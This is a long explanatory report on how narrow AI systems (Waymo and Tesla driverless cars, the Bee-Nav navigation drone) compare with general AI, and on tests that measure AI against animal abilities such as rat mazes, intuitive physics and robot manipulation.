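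In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars, which meant updating their software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo said every car had received it. Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. If that is true, the fix may have taken several attempts. NHTSA is separately investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica.

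Waymo had similar trouble with construction zones. In April and May 2026 its cars failed to recognise closed ramps and freeway work zones in Arizona and California. CBS News reported that one car carried Elliot Slade and his fiancée through a construction zone with police in pursuit. Waymo suspended freeway rides, recalled nearly 3,900 cars, and resumed the rides at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

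California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, but it suspended freeway rides in every other state too.

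Cars that handle intersections well fail at closed freeways partly because training rewards a model for its average performance, and closed freeways make up very little of that average. The data in the scaling study did include construction zones, emergency vehicles and freeways. But Baniodeh and colleagues note that uninteresting driving dominates such data, and they cite Zheng and others (2024), who got large gains by adding more rare scenes. A change that deals with the known cases may also miss a new version of the same problem, as KataGo's training on ring positions did, although KataGo faced opponents trying to trick it and the cars on Route 101 did not.

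A large fleet also meets rare events often. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, several times what one person drives in a lifetime, so an event that only one driver in five would ever meet comes up about once a week. The cars share their software, so they have the same weaknesses, which may be why three entered the same closure. But a successful fix reaches every car at once, while human drivers have to learn one by one.

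### Remote help, empty miles and cost

When a driverless Waymo car can't work out what to do, it can stop and get help from the company's remote staff. Waymo recorded 161,824 such stops in California between July and September 2026, according to Hubbard. That is about four for every 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. The number per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. If that rate holds, Waymo will need more remote help as its cars drive more, though far less labor than putting a driver in every car would require.

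A car that waits for help is usually safer than one that guesses, but it can also block the road. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars shut down in the street, and they disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks. When many cars stop at once for the same reason, they can hold up a whole district, including its fire engines.

In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles between July and September had no rider on board, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing to serve new areas, or that they were poorly distributed while freeway service was returning. Growth in rides has also slowed. Waymo gave 1.5 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier, but its weekly rate was only about 8% above its previous peak in April.

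Driverless cars still need people to clean, charge and repair them. In Nashville, the ride-hailing company Lyft does this from an 80,000-square-foot depot, and Waymo pays it a fee for each car that is ready for use. In Sriram's *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*, Lyft's finance chief, Michael Brous, said robotaxis would take "a long time" to grow to a meaningful size, for reasons including hardware, regulation and public hostility to AI. Brous is not a neutral judge, because Lyft also earns money from human drivers. But any of these obstacles could stop the service from growing even while the cars' driving kept improving.

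### Tesla's supervised and driverless cars

Tesla's customers can use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), an SAE Level 2 system, on ordinary roads and highways, but they have to watch the road and step in when needed. Tesla also runs a small driverless taxi service, which it treats as Level 4 and limits to slow streets and car parks within a fixed area.

The crash reports reflect this difference. By autumn 2026 Tesla had filed 43 reports about its taxi service, none from a highway, and the cars' median speed just before the crash was 1 mile per hour, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Tesla's new taxi, the Cybercab, had four crashes in the driverless service, all at 5 miles per hour or less. Test versions with a steering wheel and a human driver had another four, one of them at 53 miles per hour.

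Tesla reports no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, not counting miles driven with a safety monitor in the car. At the rate of Waymo's cars in Austin, the expected number of injury crashes over that distance is about two, and the chance of none is roughly one in eight. Tesla's record is therefore too short to show whether its cars are safer than Waymo's. Human drivers would have had about ten injury crashes at the rate Waymo calculates for Austin, but that rate comes from faster and busier streets than the ones Tesla has chosen.

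The supervised system is even harder to judge, because its crash record reflects both the software and the person watching it. A driver who always steps in on time can make poor software look safe. Tesla claims that the system has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead (2026), a persistent critic of the company, disputes this in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. Motorhead counts 414 crashes away from highways in which an airbag went off between January and September 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier, and argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven. This may be partly because customers now use the system more in cities, where driving is harder.

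Waymo and Tesla are both trying to build a car that can drive anywhere without supervision, and neither has done so. Waymo removed the driver first and has been adding places since. Tesla's supervised system already works almost everywhere, but the company still has to show that it can operate without a driver.

### Is driving still a narrow skill?

Waymo's system is narrow by the usual definition. It takes in a road scene and produces a path for a car. It can move to a new city or a new model of car, but it can't write a letter or load luggage. The small size of the best models in the scaling study suggests that most driving needs little general knowledge.

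In difficult cases, human drivers can draw on what they know about the world outside driving. A person who has never seen a patrol car weave across a freeway to hold back traffic will probably guess what it means, because people know what police do and why they might want everyone to slow down. Understanding cones, handwritten signs and a worker waving a flag takes the same kind of knowledge. A driving model could learn each of these separately, given enough examples, but it might learn them sooner if it began with some idea of what signs, police and road works are for.

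This is a reason for developers to use general models. In 2024, Waymo's researchers described one attempt, called EMMA. They further trained Gemini, Google's general model for text and images, to turn camera images and written directions into a path for the car. EMMA did well on planning tests, but it could handle only a few images at a time, didn't use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing, which are serious drawbacks in a car. Waymo can also use a large model during development, for example to find unusual scenes in its recordings or to train a model small enough to run in the car.

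A taxi whose software started out as a general model is no less narrow, since it still only drives. But starting from a general model changes what might limit its improvement. A chess engine improves when people work on chess engines, whereas a driving system built this way can also improve when somebody trains a better general model for different purposes.

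## A drone that navigates like a honeybee

A small drone can't carry the sensors and computers of a driverless car, so it has to navigate with much less. Bee-Nav, a navigation system from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, guides a drone back to its starting point with a neural network of at most 42 kilobytes. Its developers borrowed the method from honeybees and published it in the journal *Nature* in May 2026. Bee-Nav does one useful job, and most changes that would make it more capable would also make the drone heavier.

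### Path integration and its drift

A honeybee can leave its hive along a winding path and fly almost straight back. It does this partly by path integration, or odometry, which means keeping a running total of how far it has gone and in which direction. If it flies 300 metres east and then 400 metres north, it is 500 metres from the hive, and reversing the total gives the direct way home. In symbols,

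h = −Σ vᵢ·Δt·(cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ),

where vᵢ and θᵢ are the speed and direction of flight during each short interval Δt, and h is the home vector, the arrow that points back to the start. However long the route, the bee or drone only has to remember the two numbers that make up h.

*No Need for a Cognitive Map* describes an experiment in which Menzel and co-workers caught bees at a feeder east of the hive and released them north of the hive. The bees flew west, which would have been the way home from the feeder, and then searched in widening loops. In related work, biologists identified the nerve cells that track a bee's direction and speed. A robot running a computer model of those cells found the direct way back after a random route, according to PBS's *Bee-Brained Robot Reveals Nature's Navigation Secrets*.

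Path integration is prone to drift because every measurement of speed or direction is slightly wrong, and the errors build up. If a drone's compass reads three degrees differently on the way back than on the way out, a straight return of 300 metres leaves the drone about 16 metres from home. The drone cannot detect this error from path integration alone.

### The learning flight

Before bees start to forage, they make short looping flights around the hive. A Bee-Nav drone does the same around its starting point, taking panoramic pictures as it goes. For each picture, the drone estimates the direction and distance home by path integration, and a small neural network learns to produce that estimate from the picture alone. According to *Honeybees teach drones how to navigate*, the Delft laboratory MAVLab's own account, the drone never has to see its home, which may be tiny or hidden behind trees.

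On a mission, the drone flies out and then heads straight back by path integration. Drift brings it to the wrong spot, but if that spot is inside the area it has learned, the network can guide it the rest of the way. Outside that area, the network receives images of scenes it never trained on and may send the drone in any direction.

The learned area therefore has to extend farther from home than the drone is likely to drift. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulations with realistic drift, the network needed training on only about 0.25% to 10% of the total flight area. If both areas are circles around home, the learned area's radius is between one-twentieth and just under one-third of the drone's range, or 15 to 95 metres for a drone that flies 300 metres out. Since area grows with the square of the radius,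 a drone that drifts twice as much has to learn an area four times as large.

### How 42 kilobytes can hold the way home

*Direct learning of home vector direction for insect-inspired robot navigation* (Firlefyn, Hagenaars and de Croon, 2024) describes a forerunner from the same laboratory that also used a 42-kilobyte network, with about 11,000 parameters. The smallest driving model in Waymo's scaling study had 900,000.

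The network takes a grey panoramic image of 201 by 1,800 pixels. Two layers of small filters reduce it to 5,376 numbers, and a final layer turns these into the two coordinates of an arrow pointing home. The researchers first had the network output a single angle, which worked badly, probably because angles of 175 and −175 degrees are far apart as numbers but point in nearly the same direction.

At one byte per pixel, a single input image takes up about 362 kilobytes, more than eight times as much as the whole network. The network is therefore too small to store the views it has seen, and keeps only what it needs to turn a view into a direction.

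The direction doesn't have to be very accurate either. Each short step brings the drone closer to home as long as its heading is off by less than 90 degrees. If it is off by 60 degrees, the drone gets closer by about half the length of the step, then takes another picture and corrects its heading. In a simulated forest, the forerunner's average error was between 15 and 24 degrees.

However, the average error was a poor guide to whether the drone would get home. It was about 16 degrees when the learning flight covered a regular grid and about 20 degrees when it followed a spiral. None of the simulated drones trained on the grid reached home, while 10 of the 12 trained on the spiral did. The spiral took more pictures close to home, where the drone has to be accurate to finish. The grid-trained networks led the drones to a point slightly to one side of home.

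Firlefyn and colleagues also tested the effect of mistakes in the training directions by adding random errors, typically of about 10 degrees. The average result changed by less than one degree. Drift is a harder test because it can push many estimates the same way, so the errors don't average out, but Bee-Nav passed it on a real drone. Its network also estimates distance, which the forerunner's didn't, so the drone can fly fast when it is far away and slow down as it approaches.

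### Tests indoors and in the wind

Ou and colleagues counted a flight as a success if the drone returned to within half a metre of home. With a 3.4-kilobyte network, it succeeded on all flights of 30 to 110 metres. With the 42-kilobyte network, it succeeded on 70% of flights of 200 to 600 metres in windy conditions. DroneXL's *TU Delft Drone Flies 600 Meters Home On 42 Kilobytes* (2026) reports that Guido de Croon, who leads the research, told a Dutch newspaper that outdoor flights succeed 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the wind.

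Wind was a main cause of failure. A drone has to tilt to hold its course against a gust, which tilts the camera too and produces pictures unlike those from the learning flight. This problem didn't arise in the forerunner's simulations because the camera stayed level. Sun shining into the lens also causes trouble, and the team plans an "uncertainty stop" that would make the drone ignore confusing images. Because the long flights were also the windy ones, the results don't show how much of the drop from 100% to 70% came from distance.

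The test drone weighs about 800 grams and can fly for five to ten minutes. It carries a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap computer the size of a credit card. De Croon said in Scientific American's *Tiny robot drones learn to navigate the world like honeybees* that his team could "easily" put Bee-Nav on a drone of 50 or even 30 grams, but this is a prediction. The main chip of the Crazyflie, a 27-gram drone popular with researchers, has 192 kilobytes of working memory. The network would fit in that memory, but an image at the forerunner's resolution wouldn't, so the team would need smaller images or another chip.

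### Memory compared with map-based navigation

Most robots that navigate without GPS use simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). They build a map of their surroundings while working out where they are on it. This takes a lot more memory than navigating like a honeybee.

| Method | Memory | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Bee-Nav, small network | 3.4 kB | Flights of 30 to 110 m |
| Bee-Nav, larger network | 42 kB | Flights of 200 to 600 m |
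| Earlier small flying robot | 500 kB | An area of 4 by 5 m |
| Typical detailed 3D map | Hundreds of MB | A single room |

The figure for the earlier robot comes from De Ingenieur's *Drone learns to navigate from the honeybee*. The comparison somewhat favors Bee-Nav, because Bee-Nav's figures cover only the network, not the images, the path integration or the software that keeps the drone in the air.

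A robot with a map can plan a route to any point on it, while Bee-Nav can only go home, so part of the saving comes from giving up abilities. A drone that only has to return home doesn't need a map. Mapping also doesn't always require a large computer. *tinySLAM-based exploration with a swarm of nano-UAVs* (2023) describes a group of 27-gram drones that mapped two adjoining rooms using laser range finders and their own onboard chips.

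### Brooks's robots and the Roomba

The idea of building insect-like machines on purpose goes back to the 1980s, when many AI researchers were trying to reproduce human reasoning. Their robots built a model of the world, planned what to do and then did it, often very slowly. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought this was the wrong place to start. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he pointed out that evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects but less than half a billion to get from insects to people. He concluded that moving around and surviving in a changing world were the hard part, and that reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could do both.

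Brooks built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors, with no central model of the world. In one robot, the first layer kept it from hitting things, the second made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Each layer worked without the ones above it, and a higher layer could override a lower one. His six-legged robot Genghis climbed over rough ground and followed people using 57 very simple programs.

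Language models have since learned to write proofs and software without a body, so Brooks was wrong about the order in which these abilities had to develop, but he was closer to right about which ones were hard. Almost thirty years later, Webb's *Robots with insect brains* (2020) still called a robot with an insect's competence "an engineer's dream".

Brooks saw insects as a first step towards human-level intelligence, but the best-known product of his approach had far more limited abilities. In 2002 iRobot, which he had co-founded, began selling the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Early Roombas kept no map. They moved in spirals, followed walls and set off in a new direction when they bumped into something. This was a slow way to cover a floor, but it needed only cheap parts, and millions of people bought a Roomba.

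In 2015 iRobot introduced a Roomba that used a camera to map the home, so it could clean in rows instead of relying on chance, though it still only cleaned floors. Buyers wanted a more capable vacuum cleaner, and cameras and chips had become cheap enough to make one.

### Insect intelligence as an engineering target

De Croon, Dupeyroux, Fuller and Marshall made the general case for copying insects in *Science Robotics* in 2022. A honeybee has about a million neurons and the smallest flying wasps have fewer than 10,000, yet both fly, avoid obstacles and find food. Chips were no longer improving fast enough for engineers to assume that standard robot software would soon fit on a tiny machine. The four researchers therefore advised engineers to follow insects and look for the simplest method that does the job reliably.

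Insects can manage with small brains partly because of their bodies and movements. An insect's wing can twist passively in the air, so its brain doesn't have to control the angle. Some ants appear to turn on the spot until a view looks familiar, so they may not have to mentally rotate a remembered scene. Social insects also divide work that would be too much for one of them.

The researchers acknowledged that no study had yet shown insect-inspired navigation working reliably over long distances in large, real environments. Bee-Nav partly fills this gap, though a success rate of 70% is too low for most uses. The researchers also had a commercial interest in the argument, because Marshall was chief scientific officer of Opteran, which develops insect-inspired navigation. In a University of Sheffield announcement about the article, he said he was confident that Opteran would deliver a complete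 system for autonomous robots that year.

### Why more capability wouldn't pay

On a very small drone, extra computing shortens the flight. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026) reports that adding a 4.4-gram AI board to a Crazyflie cuts its flying time from about 440 seconds to 340. The loss comes mainly from the board's weight, since the board uses little electricity. On drones this small, all the electronics share only about 5% to 15% of the power, or 100 to 200 milliwatts. A general model that could also answer questions would reduce flying time without making the drone better at inspecting tomatoes.

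The Delft team wants growers to use light drones to look for pests and diseases in greenhouses. A grower who needs several has little reason to pay for abilities the job doesn't require. There is also no benefit in finding a cleverer way home if the drone already gets there.

Bee-Nav keeps learning after it leaves the laboratory, which most released language models don't do. In each new place, it makes a learning flight and its network's parameters change. But it learns only where home is. After learning a hundred greenhouses, it would be better only at getting home in those greenhouses, and it might not retain even that ability. When Firlefyn and colleagues trained its forerunner on images in the order it took them, it forgot the earlier ones.

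People could still build a more capable successor. De Croon's team wants drones that can fly between several remembered places, and Sean Humbert, an outside engineer quoted in Scientific American, says they will also need to avoid obstacles in cluttered surroundings. Lighter chips would allow such additions, as cheaper cameras did for the Roomba. But each addition has to be useful enough to justify its weight, and a drone can find its way home reliably without anything close to general intelligence.

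A drone with narrow abilities could still be harmful. An army could use drones that navigate without GPS, and de Croon told the Dutch newspaper that he found the prospect of military use "sad".

### One ability of a bee

Bee-Nav doesn't match a honeybee even at finding its way home. Bees forage up to 13.5 kilometres from the hive, more than twenty times as far as the drone's longest test flight, and they cope with wind. They also know more than one destination. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (Patel, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that walking bumblebees can store several home vectors in long-term memory and recall the right one at a familiar place. Bees can also take shortcuts they have never flown, though biologists disagree about whether this requires a mental map.

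A bee must do more than find its way home. MaBouDi (2026) describes how a forager must quickly decide whether to land on a flower or reject it, since a bad choice after a long flight wastes energy and a slow one may expose it to danger. Bee-Nav makes no such choices. It shows that engineers can copy one ability of an insect with few resources, but not that combining many such copies would produce anything as versatile as a bee. Tests of broader animal abilities are a better way to find out.

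## Testing AI against animal abilities

The prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that AI must match a cat or a dog before it can match a person. If so, AI would have to pass through an animal level, and its development might stop there. To find out how close AI systems are, researchers have given them versions of the tests that psychologists use on animals and infants. The results don't fit this order. Several language models score about as well as rats on mazes drawn in text, but the best system in a 2025 test did only slightly better than chance at spotting impossible events, such as a ball rolling through a wall.

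### LeCun's comparison with a cat

In February 2023, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that AI would have to reach cat and dog level before human level, and that it was nowhere near either. He said a house cat had far more common sense than any large language model. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces the post along with a later interview in which he compared the size of a cat's brain with that of language models. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with roughly 2,000 synapses each, or 1.6 trillion synapses in all. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, reportedly had about 1.76 trillion parameters. LeCun asked why a model of that size wasn't as clever as a cat, which can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason to some degree. He concluded that AI research was missing something big.

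The comparison of sizes proves little. Language Log notes that a synapse is much more complicated than a parameter, and readers commented that a cat also needs its neurons for seeing, hearing and moving. The list of abilities is more useful because researchers can test each one. According to a CNBC report repeated by Citi Newsroom, LeCun also said that AI could pass the US bar exam but couldn't load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could learn to do in ten minutes.

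His view hadn't softened by April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He called current systems "completely helpless" in the physical world and language models essentially a dead end. At best, he said, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. By then he was executive chairman of AMI Labs, a new company that had raised more than $1 billion to develop his alternative, so he has both a scientific and a financial interest in the claim.

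The alternative is a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system using it takes a particular action. A robot with a good world model could consider several ways of stacking plates, predict which would break the plates, and choose one that wouldn't. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that learn such models from video and other sensory input, have a consistent memory, and can plan and reason.

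### Moravec's paradox

The dishwasher is an example of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or do well on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Like Brooks, he explained this by how long each ability had been evolving. People see and move without noticing how difficult it is, while abstract reasoning, which is much newer, feels hard because they aren't very good at it.

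Tasks can stop fitting the pattern the paradox describes. In a lecture summarised in Weights & Biases' *Yann LeCun discusses the path to Human Level AI*, LeCun gave clearing a dinner table and driving a car as examples of physical tasks that AI couldn't do. Waymo's record shows that AI can now drive a car.

### Animal experiments turned into computer tasks

*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes the first large attempt to test machines with animal experiments. An agent, or simulated player, moves around a small three-dimensional arena, which it sees only as an image, and has to reach food before time runs out. The testbed has 300 tasks, each in three versions, and most come from published animal studies. In one, the food sits inside a transparent cylinder open only at the ends, so the agent has to move away from the food to get it. In another,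 the food rolls out of sight and the agent has to work out where it went. This tests object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist, which chicks show at a few days old.

Sixty teams entered a competition in 2019 and trained agents for four months. They could practise in the arena with all the objects, but they didn't know what the tests would be. The table shows the percentage of tests passed in some categories. The simple program just headed for anything the colour of food and avoided anything the colour of a hazard.

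| Ability | Simple program | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two visible rewards | 73% | 88% |
| Remembering which arms of a maze it has visited | 7% | 52% |
| Going around a barrier | 0% | 31% |
| Working out where food must be by elimination | 0% | 26% |
| Object permanence | 0% | 26% |
| Using tools | 1% | 10% |

Many agents had learned habits that didn't work in new situations. On tests with falling or raised food, the better entries did worse on average than the simple program, because many of them failed to recognise food in the top half of their view. They had probably trained mostly with food on the ground.

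*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compared 30 of these agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tasks. The children earned 61% of the available points on average and the agents 34%, although the children had twice as long for each task. The two groups did about equally well at going straight to food and choosing the better reward, but the agents fell behind when they had to deal with barriers or hidden food.

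Neither group did well with tools. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) reports that children also had trouble with the levels on object permanence and causal reasoning. If a ten-year-old struggles with a simulated version of something a chick can do, part of the difficulty must come from the simulation. A machine may therefore fail such a test because it lacks the animal's ability or only because it has trouble with the simulation.

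In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks to three language models that can read images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model received a picture of the arena, wrote a short script such as "turn 45 degrees, go forward ten steps", and then received another picture, for up to 30 scripts. The models passed some of the easiest tasks but almost none of the hardest. They never beat the ten best agents from 2019, and the children did better at every level. Showing the models a worked example made no clear difference.

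The controls made the tasks harder for the models. The children and the 2019 agents could adjust their course continuously, but a model that turned halfway round in one step might never see food off to the side. Mecattaf and colleagues often saw models line up with the food and narrowly miss it. Developers have since replaced all three models, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

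### Rat mazes drawn in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tests more recent models on nine standard rat and mouse experiments, converted into grids of text characters. A model can move forward, turn or stay where it is, and it can keep notes of up to 500 characters. It isn't told the goal and has to work it out from the rewards it receives, as a rat does in an unfamiliar apparatus.

Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 78.9% for rodents. Three other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also beat the rodents, while the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) scored 68% and random moves scored 38%. The biggest improvement was on the radial arm maze, where the animal has to collect food from four of the eight arms without revisiting any arm. Opus 4.7 succeeded every time on this maze, compared with about 70% of the time for rodents and at most 10%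 for any open-weight model.

These results don't show that Opus 4.7 is as clever as a rat. Bugaud roughly estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves, not from results in the same mazes. In the standard view, the model sees the whole maze from above, which a rat never does. One test is to find a platform hidden under water, but the text map marks the platform with a symbol, so a simple program that heads for the symbol always succeeds.

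The scoring method also raises the models' scores. Each maze comes in three views, with ten attempts in each, and only a model's best view counts. Under this rule, luck would raise the average score of a model that succeeds 70% of the time in every view to about 82%. Bugaud reports that counting only the standard view lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, which could be above or below the rodents' score.

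### A world model trained on video

Researchers can also test systems built on LeCun's own approach. V-JEPA 2, which he and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, learns from video with parts covered up. A second network summarises the covered parts as a set of numbers, and V-JEPA 2 predicts those numbers instead of the individual pixels. This lets it ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

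Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. According to *World Models* (2026), it then needed less than 62 hours of robot video to learn how a robot arm's actions change the camera image. To move an object, the system starts with a picture of the desired result, predicts the effects of possible actions, and picks the ones that should bring the scene closest to it. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way, although V-JEPA 2 had no training data from either laboratory.

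*Orca* (2026) lists several successors. V-JEPA 2.1 captures finer detail, Causal-JEPA covers up whole objects so that the model has to learn how they affect one another, and LeWorldModel is a small version that learns directly from pixels. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that a common form of this approach, which predicts a single frame at a time, can't learn how fast things are moving, because a still picture of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether it is rising or falling. Giving the model a separate representation of motion fixed this and improved planning.

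### Spotting impossible events

Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so psychologists can learn what infants expect by showing them events that seem impossible. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar test for AI, built from 1,416 computer-generated videos. It covers four principles: objects still exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another.

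Each scene comes in four versions. For example, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and the ball either changes course or carries straight on. Carrying straight on is normal when the path is clear but impossible when it is blocked, so a system can't pass by learning that certain movements look odd.

The researchers asked language models whether each video was plausible. For systems that predict video, such as V-JEPA 2, they measured how far each prediction was from what happened and treated a large error as surprise. The table compares the results with those on an older, simpler test. Guessing would score 50%.

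| System | Older test | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 54% |
| People | not tested | 96% |

V-JEPA was almost perfect on the older test, so what it learned may work only in simple scenes. The new videos have realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Limited memory is probably part of the problem, because these systems process only a short stretch of video at a time and can lose track of a hidden object. But LeCun's list also included memory, which a cat needs when it waits at a mouse hole.

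Later work on V-JEPA 2 gave a similar result. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports training a simple classifier on the model's internal values instead of measuring its surprise. The classifier distinguished possible events from impossible ones with only about 58% accuracy.

The language models in the IntPhys 2 study are now old, but a newer one has also done badly on a related test, Physion++. The test asks systems to predict whether objects in a video will touch, which depends on hidden properties such as friction. The videos come in pairs that look the same at the moment of prediction but end differently, and a system has to get both right. *PhysMind* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 22.4% of the pairs right, compared with 22.9% for random guessing. The PhysMind system, which turns each video into a simulation it can run, got only 27.1%.

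### Robots and unfamiliar objects

A cat can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and jump onto the worktop. Robots are much less adaptable, although the latest ones learn from a wide range of data. Many now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested four robot models on real tasks: cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. The best, π0, succeeded about 72% of the time under familiar conditions and about 58% with unfamiliar objects. ACT, a smaller model, fell from 48% to 5%. The other two succeeded about 13% of the time under familiar conditions. On a different set of real tasks in *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), ACT succeeded 18% of the time under familiar conditions and 8% under unfamiliar ones. The difference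 between ACT's 48% and 18% shows how much success rates depend on the choice of tasks.

Longer household jobs are harder. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) examined the winner of a 2025 competition with 50 simulated chores, such as cleaning, storing and cooking. Robots completed so few of them that the analysis relied mainly on a score that gives credit for partly finished jobs. Xiaomi has had better results with a model trained on more data, over 100,000 hours of real robot movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports a success rate of 57.4% on RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated kitchen tasks, nearly 11 percentage points above the previous best.

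General models can also control robots without special training. *Embo-Harness* (2026) shows models using robots to fold clothes, pour water and put a flower in a vase. The first grasp often fails, and the model then looks again and corrects itself. These are selected successes, so they don't show how often the method works, but they do show that general models are not completely helpless at physical tasks.

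*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) gives success rates for ten vision-language models on 157 simulated tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 126. There were only eight tasks that all ten models completed, and seven of those came from a simulated home where the model issues commands and doesn't have to control a body. Of the tokens Astra used on tasks it failed, 64% went to eight tasks that involved sitting.

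None of these tests took place in a real home that was new to the robot, so they don't show how a robot would cope with everything a pet encounters on its first day in a new house.

### Is the problem data, hardware or method?

Robots may simply need more data. Developers can collect trillions of words from the internet, but somebody has to record robot movements. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours are less than a quarter of what Waymo's scaling study used for driving alone. Xiaomi's results suggest that more data helps.

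The amount of data alone doesn't explain the failures on video, though. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, about seven times as long as a cat lives, and still did little better than guessing on IntPhys 2. The kind of data may matter more. A kitten pushes things off tables and sees what happens, while V-JEPA 2 trained mostly on videos that people chose to film. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, makes a similar case in its title. If that is right, robots that handle objects all day could provide the missing data, and the problem would partly go away as people use more of them.

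Hardware is another possible explanation. Robot hands are clumsy and most have little sense of touch, so a robot may drop a cup even when its software has planned the right movement. Poor controls also held back the language models in Animal-AI. But a system doesn't need hands to detect whether a ball has rolled through a wall, so hardware can't explain the results on IntPhys 2 or Physion++.

LeCun thinks language models are built on the wrong method, and they have done badly on these video tests, but so have systems built on his own method. One of those systems, V-JEPA 2, beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on IntPhys 2 by only two points. The evidence supports his claim that machines lack something cats have, but it doesn't yet show that world models will provide it.

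The gap may also be closing. The radial arm maze was nearly impossible for open-weight models but easy for Opus 4.7, which Bugaud takes as evidence that language models have no built-in limit on this kind of memory. Progress is easier to find in text than in video or with real objects, partly because few of these studies have tested the newest models. The older intuitive physics test is also a reason for caution, since V-JEPA's near-perfect score on it did not carry over to more realistic scenes.

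### Is intelligence one ladder?

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) ranks its tests roughly by difficulty. Nematode worms can solve some of the easiest, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees can solve the hardest. If intelligence were a single scale, a system that could do something difficult could also do everything easier.

This is partly true for systems of the same kind. Crosby and colleagues found that the two best entries in the 2019 competition were also the most consistent across categories. A better training method seems to improve many abilities at once, and larger or better-trained language models are usually better at many tasks.

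No single ranking of rats, a simple learning program and language models fits the results of Bugaud's shuttle-box and maze tests. In a shuttle box, a rat learns to cross to the other side when it gets a warning, before a shock arrives. Rats avoid the shock about 70% of the time. In Bugaud's text version, a very simple learning program that keeps a table of what worked before succeeded every time, but it failed every maze that required finding a way around. Most of the leading language models did well in the mazes but succeeded only 10% to 40% of the time in the shuttle box. One open-weight model, weaker overall, reached 95% in the shuttle box. Bugaud suggests that the leading models may be too cautious about acting early.

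The contrast is even sharper in vision. Frontier models now solve research-level mathematics problems and write much of their developers' code. Yet *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved only nine of 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the loops in a tangle, and Claude Fable 5 solved three. Three people averaged 96%. A cat would presumably score zero, so this is another ability that doesn't fit on the ladder. A model's performance can also differ between abilities that seem closely related. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) ranks 14 video models, and the best one at showing objects fall and collide ranked only moderately well at keeping track of hidden objects.

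LeCun may still be right that human-level AI has to include what a cat can do. People also remember where things are and know that a cup will fall if they push it off a table, so a machine that couldn't do this wouldn't match a person at everything. But that doesn't mean that AI has to master these abilities before it can surpass people at mathematics or programming, and AI has not developed in that order.

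There is no dog level at which the whole AI field would stop. A company could choose a list of things dogs do, build a robot that does them and stop there, much as Bee-Nav's developers copied one ability of a bee. Meanwhile, other developers could keep improving language models, whether or not those models ever learned physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

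## Predicted plateaus in language models

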